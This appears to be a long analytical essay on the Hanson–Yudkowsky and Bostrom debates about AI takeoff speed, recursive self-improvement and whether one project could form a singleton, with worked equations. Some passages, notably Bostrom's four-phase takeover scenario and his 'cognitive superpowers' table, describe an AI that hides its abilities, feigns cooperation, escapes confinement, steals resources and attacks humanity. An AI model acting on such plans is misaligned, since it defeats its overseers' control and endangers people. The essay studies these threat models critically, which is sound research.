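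The earlier jumps differed in how widely the gains spread. The ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every other form, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads over their neighbours. Hanson attributed the difference to leaks of information. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind a better human brain, so this innovation could spread only as humans spread. Farmers could copy one another, and so could factory owners. He added that a winner's lead tends to be smaller when competitors share standards, when they need each other's products, and when quality depends on many small choices instead of a few crucial ones.

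Yudkowsky distrusted this use of history. Past technological progress came from human engineers, whose brains all ran at about the same speed. He saw little reason for the same trends to continue if minds a million times faster did the engineering. Three or four past jumps are also a small sample for predicting who would benefit from the next one. However, Hanson's point about leaks would hold even if the trend ended, as long as other projects had some way to learn or buy what the leader knows.

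Hanson thought that software emulations of human brains would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. An emulation starts with the abilities of the person whose brain it copies, so it skips much of the bootstrapping step. He wrote that dozens of groups would try to build one once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he could not see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He expected some project to start selling emulations when they became cheaper than skilled workers, because the revenue would be hard to resist even if sales helped competitors to copy the product. The winners might make trillions of dollars, but they would still have competitors.

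The researcher Carl Shulman objected in a guest post and comments that a project might want power more than profit. A government could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them, which would all start with the same aims. The copies could improve the technology in secret, and the government could sell nothing until it was far ahead. Shulman also noted that Hanson's scenario required strong control over emulations, since owners would regularly shut down those with obsolete skills and still have to keep their property safe from revolt. He argued that a government with that much control could use emulations to set up a singleton.

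Hanson replied that he had in mind only modest control, such as repossessing hardware as lenders repossess cars, which fell far short of what a totalitarian world government would need. He doubted that copies would stay united, since even twins fight. Shulman asked him how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead would be to succeed, and Hanson replied without giving a figure. Shulman's objection is serious, because much of the leakage in Hanson's scenario comes from companies that want customers. Hanson also answered that people should avoid treating a new technology as a total war, since enough people expecting one would bring it about. That is sensible advice, but it does not make a secret project less likely to win if someone tries one.

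### Content against architecture

The two men also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky emphasised its architecture, the basic design by which it learns and reasons, while Hanson emphasised its content, the many particular things it knows. If architecture matters most, one team might find a much better design and gain an enormous advantage at once. But if content matters most, that team would still have to collect the content, and its rivals could collect it too.

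Hanson defended Lenat's Cyc against Yudkowsky, who admired EURISKO but thought Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who thought so highly of EURISKO should consider the lesson Lenat, its creator, had drawn from it, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson conceded that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

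Yudkowsky denied that Cyc knew much. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI program with a random string of letters to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. He thought Cyc would have only a web of meaningless labels, apart from a few simple mathematical objects. He added that a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet no one can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, so a mind needs the right architecture before it can take in this kind of content. Hanson pointed out that replacing every word a person hears or speaks with a random string would also destroy that person's ability to converse. The test therefore can't distinguish real from fake knowledge when the knowledge is about language.

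In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds with cities. He cited an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and he attributed most of this value to the way the city brings people together. Yet he noted that no one worries that a genius will discover the perfect theory of cities, build a city based on it and use the profits to conquer the world. He argued that cities improve gradually because they depend on getting many interdependent details right, and he expected the same of minds. But a developer can copy a program in minutes and test a thousand variations at once, which is impossible with a city, so gradual improvement could still be much faster for software.

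Recent language models fit neither view completely. They owe much of their ability to a vast amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's emphasis on content. But a general learning method extracted their knowledge from that text, without anyone typing it in as Lenat's staff did, which supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture. Google researchers published the basic design in 2017 and other companies adopted it, as one would expect from Hanson's account of leaks. Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their dispute that year, this time about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human examples.

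### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky based his case on the distinction he had drawn in 2002 between weak and strong self-improvement. He now described natural selection and human engineering as forms of optimisation, meaning that they hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Neither had done much to improve itself, so he expected an AI that substantially improved itself to progress very differently from anything in history.

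Yudkowsky listed several ways in which steady effort can produce a sudden gain. In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one. Farming, for example, led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. In a cycle, the results of a process feed back into it. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Recursion occurs when an improvement changes the mind that makes the improvements. He added "magic", his word for advances that a less capable mind would not foresee, as the Victorians did not foresee nanotechnology. Magic is a reason to be uncertain about what a very capable AI could do, but it doesn't help show that an AI would become that capable.

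Yudkowsky's main example of a cascade was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genetic material, by his figure, and their lines separated only a few million years ago, but their abilities differ vastly. He guessed that the ability to model other minds led to better self-knowledge, then to language, then to politics, in which individuals who could outwit the rest had an advantage. Natural selection did not have to speed up, because each change made the next one more useful. If so, a small difference in design can produce a very large difference in ability, and an AI developer might make such a gain without expecting it.

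Hanson tested the general theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should follow inventions such as writing and science. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. He thought that industry owed more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to rank inventions this way. He said that changes to the process are rare, and that an ordinary invention can also have a huge effect if it makes many others possible. This answers Hanson's objection, but it also means that history can do little to confirm the theory.

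Hanson's other objection, about the bootstrapping step, was that an AI might be able to change every part of itself and still have nothing like the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky did not dispute this for weak systems. He compared a weak AI to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and he expected progress to be flat below a certain threshold and explosive above it. He thought EURISKO had recursion but lacked insight.

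### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky explained why a threshold might matter by describing the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. For a self-improving AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement causes.

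Suppose an AI starts with one unit of improvement and each round's gain is *k* times the previous one, so the gain in round *n* is *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.99, the gain in round 1,000 is about 0.00004 units, and the total never exceeds 100. If *k* is 1.01, the gain in round 1,000 is about 21,000 units, and the total by then is about 2 million. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first, since the gains in round 10 are 0.90 and 1.10 units.

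Yudkowsky's example of a low *k* was an optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs to run faster. Suppose the compiler makes itself 20 per cent faster and then uses the time it saves to look for more improvements. With a *k* of only 0.2, its total gain might rise to 24 per cent, then to 24.8 per cent, but it would never exceed 25 per cent.

Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that it grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. An AI that can improve by editing its software might complete a round in hours, while one that needs a new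 chip factory would take years.

The reactor also behaved in an interesting way before it reached the threshold. Each time Fermi's team pulled out the control rod a little, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that still depends on people. If they contribute *h* units of improvement in every round, and each unit leads to *k* more in the next, the total per round settles at

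*h* / (1 − *k*).

The AI doubles the effect of the human work when *k* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *k* is 0.9. An AI could therefore speed up research greatly during the bootstrapping step and still stop without its developers. Other projects would also have some warning that the threshold was near, unless *k* rose very quickly.

But software improvements, unlike uranium atoms, are not all alike. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no one can keep repeating the same improvement to the same line of code, and in 2013 he said he did not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, *k* may start above 1 and soon fall below it. The reactor example shows that a smooth increase in ability can cause an abrupt change in growth, but it provides no evidence about the value of *k* for an actual AI.

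### How much a project can do alone

The world's *k* can also be very different from a single company's. Suppose that each improvement leads to an average of 1.05 more improvements worldwide, but only a tenth of these occur inside the company that made it. The world's *k* is 1.05, so progress continues, but the company's *k* is about 0.1, so it could not keep improving for long by itself. Yudkowsky concluded that a project can outrun the world only if it brings most of the work that drives its progress in-house.

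Yudkowsky illustrated this with nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything from individual atoms, including copies of themselves. Their owner would not need Intel or an electricity company. He allowed that such machines might arrive gradually, at first making 25 per cent of their own parts, then 50 and then 90, so that several countries would have nearly complete versions before anyone had a full one. But he thought races would be much less stable after that. If emulated researchers ran 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of one day would give them about 27 years of extra working time. He did not expect this exact scenario but used it to show how a small lead could grow once a project no longer needed outside suppliers.

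Hanson answered with *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that futurists tend to imagine technologies as self-sufficient as a small tribe, although real economies have become more interdependent. Small isolated groups can do more than they used to, but groups that trade can do far more. Even fully automated factories might specialise and send parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer did not send its hard calculations to distant specialised processors, although sending data cost almost nothing. That example is less convincing now, since people use AI mostly by sending requests to data centres full of specialised chips.

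Their disagreement depended heavily on how fast an AI would improve relative to the length of its lead. If two projects follow the same path and one is six months ahead, the leader is twice as capable when ability doubles every six months, 64 times as capable when it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable when it doubles every week. Hanson found extremely fast growth the hardest part of Yudkowsky's argument to believe. He saw nothing in past trends to suggest that an AI could double its ability in about an hour, long before other teams could react.

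However, Hanson himself forecast that the world economy would double every week to month. Even at the slower rate, a single project growing by itself would be about 4,000 times ahead of its nearest rival if that rival were a year behind. Hanson did not expect such a lead because he thought the growth would come from the whole economy, with each project depending on the others. His case against a singleton therefore depends much more on spillover than on slow progress, and it would fail if one project could grow this fast without the others.

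Yudkowsky thought that sharing might not be enough to prevent this. He accepted that it could keep the race for nanotechnology balanced, because a project that used everyone's discoveries would control only a small part of the total progress. With AI, he expected that even if projects shared everything up to a certain day, one of them could still make the next discovery alone and gain the option of taking over the world. Hanson replied that he had not yet seen the very good argument Yudkowsky needed to show that AI was so different from every earlier technology.

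### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky tried to define the dispute more precisely in his 2013 paper, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He identified the main issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking an AI can do after using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

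He described three possible answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because returns shrink very quickly. If an AI's ability improves only by the logarithm of the work *w* it puts in, a million units of work bring a gain of about 13.8 units. Adding those 13.8 units to the original million and starting again raises the gain by only about 0.00001. Even millions of copies of a great scientist would achieve little more than one, and might not be worth the cost of running them.

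In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. The first AIs do a small part of the world's research, and their share grows as they become cheaper. The growth rate rises gradually, so people have some time to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round is short. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computing power, until it can work out how proteins fold. It then emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. This last part is much less well supported than the first. AlphaFold, a specialised program that does no AI research, has since predicted the structures of most known proteins, and no one has used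 it to build such a factory.

The economist Bryan Caplan found even gradual superintelligence hard to believe. On Econlib (2013), he agreed with Hanson that its arrival would be gradual and decentralised if it happened at all. But he observed that very clever adults don't keep getting cleverer, even if they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. The example of clever adults is weak evidence about AI, because people can't edit their own brains as programmers edit software. Self-reinforcing processes probably do level off, but an AI's progress could do so far above human ability.

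To decide between such positions, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. He named the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as possible evidence. For example, if every step in intelligence needed ten times as much natural selection as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not, which counts against the fizzle. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is, because no one knows how to compare the size of the two steps, and problems that are easy for evolution may be hard for engineers.

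Chess programs provide a cleaner measure, since researchers can compare the strength of different programs on the same computer and of the same program on different computers. This separates the progress due to better algorithms from the progress due to better hardware. But chess is a narrow task, and although Moore's law covers a whole industry, that industry's researchers were human throughout.

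These observations all concern the size of *k*. In his paper, Yudkowsky treats this separately from the questions of whether one project would keep the gains and what minimum conditions would start an explosion. Hanson returned to the first of those questions in 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

### Who supplies the missing abilities

Hanson assumed that a large community of companies and researchers would find the thousands of small improvements an AI needed, and would sell or leak them to other projects. An AI that became good at research would join this community as one more contributor. Its rivals would therefore go through the bootstrapping step at about the same time, using many of the same tools.

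Yudkowsky, as in his three-stage plan of 2001, relied on a project's own programmers to improve the AI until it could do AI theory for itself, a point he called a watershed. After that, the AI would make the remaining improvements. He did not expect rivals to benefit much from them. AI projects in 2008 had little in common, so an improvement to one system might be useless in another, and a team with a crucial insight could reach the watershed well before the others. He allowed that several AIs might trade improvements and advance together. But people could not install those improvements in their own brains, so the AIs might reach an agreement among themselves that excluded humanity.

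Yudkowsky could be wrong about how much the projects' designs would differ and still be right about the outcome, if AIs improved so quickly after the watershed that a few weeks' lead was decisive. Hanson's position depends on the spillover continuing after AIs have taken over most of the research, when a leading project would need less outside help and have less reason to sell what it had learned.

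## Bostrom's route to a singleton and Hanson's objection, 2014

An AI project needs to exchange ideas with others until it produces most of its progress itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described how a project might reach that point and what it could do afterwards. He thought a singleton was likely to follow unless the projects had already begun to collaborate extensively. Hanson reviewed the book the same year and still could not see how one project could improve so much faster than the rest of the world.

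### Optimization power, recalcitrance and the crossover

Bostrom compared AI systems with two fixed levels of ability. The human baseline is what a representative adult could do in 2014 with the information and tools available in a developed country. The civilization baseline is what all of humanity could do together at that time. A takeoff begins when a system reaches the human baseline and ends when it is far above the civilization baseline. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries.

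The speed depends on two quantities. Optimization power, *O*, is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance, *R*, is the system's resistance to improvement, so a system with high recalcitrance gains little from each unit of effort. If *I* is the system's intelligence, then

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

The effort comes from the system, the project's staff, and the rest of the world, whose better chips and published research the project can use. The crossover is the point after which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. If the staff contribute 30 units of effort and the rest of the world 50, the system reaches the crossover when it contributes 80. Hiring more staff makes the system improve faster, but it also raises the amount the system must contribute to reach the crossover.

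Suppose that recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*, outsiders contribute a constant effort *c*, and the system contributes effort equal to its own intelligence. Then

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)/*k*,

and a system that starts with intelligence *I*₀ has, after time *t*,

*I*(*t*) = (*I*₀ + *c*)*e*^(*t*/*k*) − *c*.

This growth is exponential, and once the system is far past the crossover, it doubles every 0.69*k*. In a box on the kinetics of an intelligence explosion, Bostrom solved the same case but left out outside help, which removes *c* and leaves a pure exponential. He thought the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios, but the equation does not give a value for *k*.

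Growth is faster still if each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose that recalcitrance equals *k*/*I*, so that a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(*c* + *I*)/*k*,

and intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time,

*T* = (*k*/*c*) ln(1 + *c*/*I*₀).

At the crossover *I*₀ equals *c*, so *T* is (*k*/*c*) ln 2, the same time the system took to double when outsiders did all the work. In Bostrom's example, that doubling time is 18 months. After the crossover, the system doubles in 7.5 months, becomes a thousand times as capable in just under 18, and would be infinitely capable at 18. The formula gives the same figures. Bostrom added that real growth would slow as the system approached the physical limits of computing.

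Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on the history of computing, in which capacity doubled about every 18 months. He assumed that the effort behind this was roughly constant, although research effort on chips rose a great deal. The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. If *I* is computing capacity, steady doubling under constant effort means falling recalcitrance, and the equation makes *I* infinite in a finite time. If *I* is the number of doublings so far, the same history means constant recalcitrance, and *I* grows exponentially without becoming infinite. Bostrom called the equation qualitative and offered both cases only as illustrations.

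### Why the last stretch might be easy

Bostrom argued that recalcitrance could be low just when an AI reached human level. He imagined an AI that acts on the better of two answers, one from a part that uses specialised tricks and one from a part that reasons generally. As long as the general reasoner is worse, improving it does not affect the AI's performance. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system starts to improve quickly, even though its developers are working no harder. In that case, the bootstrapping step would end with little warning.

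He also thought that an AI might be able to use large existing resources, which he called overhangs. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but as fast as TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages, could master everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks. This would be a content overhang. A hardware overhang exists if the first human-level program needs only a small part of the computing power that its owner could buy. Bostrom estimated that a million dollars could expand a system running on one personal computer by a factor of thousands, but he acknowledged that expanding a system that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more.

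An online reading group discussed takeoff speed in *Superintelligence 6*, part of its chapter-by-chapter reading of the book. One participant asked why a machine that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and thought that a project would probably have used any easy source of improvement long before then. The participant was right about content, since developers trained language models on a large part of the public internet while the models were still poor at research. More of the hardware overhang remains, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it, and a company can move those copies from serving customers to doing research.

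Bostrom expected optimization power to grow even if recalcitrance stayed constant. People would put more money and effort into a system that showed promise, and later the system would take over the work of improving itself. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that promising projects routinely attract more effort without coming to rival the whole world. In *Superintelligence 7*, the discussion of Bostrom's next chapter, Katja Grace (2014) argued that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project therefore cannot count on having a large lead when it reaches the crossover, and would have to gain most of its lead afterwards.

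### Benthall on the limits of data

Recalcitrance could also rise with intelligence. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considered a system whose recalcitrance grows in proportion to its intelligence. As the system becomes more intelligent, it can put in more effort, but the work becomes harder at the same rate, so its intelligence grows by about the same amount each year. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so there is no explosion.

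Bostrom had mentioned this possibility, although Benthall wrote that he had not. Bostrom noted that people often make the easiest improvements first, and he compared the work to a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy at the edges, harder in the middle and easy again near the end. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was possible even if recalcitrance rose slightly. He and Benthall disagreed about how steeply recalcitrance would rise. If it rises with the square root of intelligence, for example, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

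To find out, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. He used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis *H* in the light of data *D*:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*)*P*(*H*)/*P*(*D*).

Here *P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability that the system assigned to the hypothesis before it saw the data. A system could make better predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data. Benthall argued that self-modification alone soon stops producing improvements. No calculation can be more accurate than an exact one, and the hardware limits the speed. A system has no intelligent way to choose a better prior without evidence, and it has to get new data from the outside world.

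A system that estimates how often a coin lands heads from 100 tosses will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and more thought won't improve the estimate. Reducing the typical error to half a point takes 10,000 tosses. Many questions in medicine and the social sciences are similar. If an AI needs the answers in order to improve or to gain power, it will have to wait for the data.

But Benthall's limits do not show how close a system already is to them. An AI that uses a crude approximation to Bayes' rule could improve enormously before it calculated exactly. Bostrom's content overhang also matters, because people have recorded far more data than anyone has fully understood. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses from observations Tycho Brahe had already made, so he needed a better hypothesis more than he needed new data. Programs can also generate some kinds of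 data by playing games against copies of themselves or checking mathematical proofs.

Benthall's argument about priors is true by definition, because he used "prior" to mean whatever a system has not learned from data. In practice, engineers change how a learning program generalises and keep the changes that improve its predictions on data they have set aside. An AI could do the same. Benthall conceded that his argument was not decisive, and concluded that people worried about AI should focus more on who can collect and store data. This matters for the race between projects, because a shortage of data slows them all equally only if they have access to the same data.

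### From AI research to other powers

Bostrom also had an answer for any abilities the AI might still lack after the self-improvement loop had run. He listed six strategically important tasks and called great skill at any of them a cognitive superpower.

| Superpower | Skill | What an AI could gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and programming | Greater intelligence |
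| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting | Distant goals, even against clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, or release from a sealed computer |
| Hacking | Finding security flaws | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing new technology | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Valuable intellectual work | Money to buy hardware, services and influence |

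Bostrom accepted that an early self-improving AI might resemble a clever, socially inept programmer, but he denied that it would stay that way. An AI with enough skill at intelligence amplification could build whatever it lacked, including a module for empathy or political judgement, so all other abilities would be within its "indirect reach". An AI that started out good at strategy instead might arrange for human researchers to make it more intelligent.

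This is more convincing about what an AI could eventually learn than about how soon it could learn it, since skills such as persuasion need practice on people. Bostrom said that if a system has no intelligent opponents, its starting abilities hardly matter above a low threshold, because it can take its time. He thought humanity in 2014 already had the abilities to settle much of the accessible universe, if it were united, patient and careful. A system with rivals has limited time, so it matters how quickly it can acquire the missing skills.

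Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. It amplifies its intelligence very rapidly and uses that intelligence to develop the other five superpowers.

In the covert preparation phase, the AI makes a plan and hides its abilities by pretending to be cooperative. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or escapes through a security flaw. It then earns or steals money, acquires more computers and recruits people to do physical work. Bostrom thought that a single compliant helper would probably be enough, and illustrated this with Yudkowsky's story about emailing protein designs to laboratories. In the overt implementation phase,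 the AI no longer needs secrecy. It might first attack humanity with a weapon it has prepared, or just begin construction on a scale that destroys people's habitat.

Bostrom warned readers not to put much weight on the details, since a superintelligent system would probably find a better plan. That is reasonable for the last two phases. But the story assumes that the AI has no peers, which has to be a result of the second phase. If several AIs of similar ability existed after that phase, they might notice the AI's preparations or be making their own.

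### Why the leader might win

Bostrom argued separately that there might be no peers. He looked at six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country trailed by about 49 months on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb and 60 on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The gap was about 4 months for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and about 1 month for human spaceflight.

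These gaps are much longer than a fast takeoff, so the first AI project would probably finish before the second had begun. They are much shorter than a slow takeoff, during which several projects would advance together. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The modest initial lead becomes decisive because most of the growth comes at the end.

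The example assumes that the rival learns nothing useful from the leader. Bostrom recognised that imitation usually helps followers, as a cyclist benefits from riding close behind another. But a cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter, and a project too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company. An unhappy employee can take a company's methods to a competitor, but an AI's parts need not have interests of their own that would lead them to do this.

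An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected the plan. Bostrom argued that people may hold back from seizing power because they are often unwilling to gamble what they have, are unsure what will happen, or fear betrayal by fellow conspirators. He thought that these reasons might not restrain a unified AI, and that a large enough technological lead would also make a takeover much easier.

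The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a small project. Grace noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that no small group inside the project could easily have used the bomb to rule. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project they thought was close to a takeoff. If they succeeded, the winner might be a great power with an AI. It would be less surprising for a great power to form a singleton than for a laboratory that begins with a tiny share of the world's resources to do so.

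In the discussion that Grace led, Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, replied to a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to compete with the rest of the world. He pointed out that even this rise would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought others were more likely to confiscate such a company's assets than it was to steal theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in abilities, especially an unexpected one, would give someone a decisive strategic advantage.

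Other participants argued that a takeover doesn't require most of the world's wealth. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each began with a few hundred Spanish soldiers and brought down an empire of millions. Smallpox and large numbers of local allies helped them, so their success owed less to technology than it might seem. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts about AI, answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes win, but the defeated empires had never met such an enemy, and a world with many advanced AI projects would be much better prepared.

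### Hanson's objection

Hanson complained that Bostrom had explored the consequences of a local takeoff at length without giving much reason to expect one. He accepted that AI would transform the economy, but not that a single small project could take over the world within weeks.

Hanson began by defining intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. The brain does these tasks by combining modules, which are parts with particular skills that evolution has refined. Because most tasks use many modules, some people can be better than others at nearly everything even if no single module produces general intelligence.

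Software is made of modules too, and for seventy years programmers had been improving old ones, adding new ones and finding ways to combine them. Progress was slow because a module that works in one setting often fails in a slightly different one. A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules. To beat the rest of the world at innovation, it would need much better versions of nearly all of them. Hanson did not believe that a project the size of those that produced atomic bombs or rockets could achieve this.

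Hanson allowed that better software makes it easier to write still better software. But if this feedback works about as well outside the project as inside it, the project gains no advantage. As with UberTool, he thought secrecy would have a drawback, in this case the loss of revenue the project needed to grow.

Hanson asked readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who knew that something called industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry, waves it about in the city square and commands everyone to bow down. But industry grew up in thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson thought that superintelligence would develop the same way, and that no one could improve it all at once because it had no single part to improve.

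Hanson made an exception for brain emulations. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the first working one could bring a large and sudden gain. He therefore thought a project could suddenly gain a broad set of abilities by copying them from a brain, but not by developing them.

Hanson misread Bostrom's graph in one of his criticisms. He took the flat lines for human and civilization ability to mean that the rest of the world was hardly improving, but Bostrom had defined those lines as fixed at their 2014 level. Still, the graph leaves Hanson's question open, because it shows a project overtaking the world as it was in 2014 rather than the world of the project's own time.

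Later developments have supported Hanson's account of intelligence less than his account of competition. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do enormously better than another. Since then, general training methods have let developers improve many of a language model's skills at once, including programming, translation and mathematics. He also thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks much too slow. However, rival companies soon adopted the same general training methods, which fits his account of competition.

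### How spillover affects a lead

The following example is an original illustration, not a model that Hanson or Bostrom used. Let *P* be the ability of one project and *W* that of the rest of the world, with *P* = 1 and *W* = 100 at the start. Each grows at a rate *k* from its own work and also benefits from a share *s* of the other's:

d*P*/d*t* = *k*(*P* + *sW*),

d*W*/d*t* = *k*(*W* + *sP*).

If *s* is zero, the project and the rest of the world grow exponentially at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 1:100 even though the project improves itself without limit. If *s* is above zero, the ratio moves towards 1. With *s* = 0.1, the project is nearly half the size of the rest of the world by the time the two together have grown about 245-fold. But it never overtakes the rest of the world, because the extra help it receives shrinks as it catches up.

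Sharing does not let a small company grow to match the rest of the world combined. The equations give that impression because they treat the rest of the world as one large rival. If it instead consists of 100 projects of size 1, and all 101 projects learn equally from one another, they grow together and each keeps its share. If one of them begins with twice the ability of the others, its ratio to each of the others shrinks towards 1. Either way, spillover in both directions prevents any project from pulling ahead.

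Accelerating returns do not automatically help the project. Remove the spillover and suppose that each side's ability *X* grows at the rate

d*X*/d*t* = *kX*^1.5.

Ability then becomes infinite after a time of 2/(*k*√*X*₀), where *X*₀ is the starting level. This time is 2/*k* for the project and 0.2/*k* for the rest of the world, provided that the world pools its gains. Faster-than-exponential growth favours whoever starts with more ability.

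A project can still win if the world is divided. Suppose the rest of the world consists of 100 projects of size 1 that share nothing, and the leader has a size of 2. The leader's ability becomes infinite after about 1.41/*k*. By then, each of the others is only about 12 times as able as it was at the start. The lead is decisive because there is no spillover to erase it.

The alternative is a higher *k*. With no spillover, a project that grows at twice the world's rate catches up when the world has grown a hundredfold and the project ten-thousandfold. If the world doubles every fifteen years, as Hanson estimated in 2014, this takes about a century. To catch up within a month, the project would have to double about every four and a half days.

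A secretive project that learns from others and gives nothing back also gains on them, even with the same *k*. If the world gains nothing from the project in the first pair of equations, the ratio *P*/*W* rises by *ks* per unit of time, so the project eventually overtakes the world. With *s* = 0.1, this happens only after the world has grown about 20,000-fold, and the project must fund itself until then without selling its methods.

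Bostrom's crossover could give a project the higher *k*. The project would grow faster than its rivals if its AI did most of its research, and did it much better than any AI they could build or buy. But if rivals have AIs that are nearly as good, they pass their own crossovers soon afterwards and their growth rates rise too.

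## Whether a singleton could come from a gradual path, 2017 to 2023

In 2014, Hanson and Bostrom argued about systems that no one had built. In October 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described a program that had taught itself the board game Go, progressing from random moves to far above human level in three days. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much this mattered for their dispute. Over the next six years, much of the debate turned to the gradual path and whether a world with many capable AI systems could still end up under a single agency.

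### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to imitate human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games, starting from the rules and a neural network full of random numbers.

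For any position, the network gives a probability *p* for each possible move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure then uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, and produces a new set of probabilities, *π*. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses much better moves than the network does alone. AlphaGo Zero plays whole games against itself in this way and records the result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

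(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

plus a small penalty for large numbers in the network. The squared term is large when the network forecasts the wrong winner, and the other term is large when it disagrees with the search. After training, the network can guess at once what it previously took a search to find. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves for the network to learn from. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, noted that each round improves the program by only a small amount.

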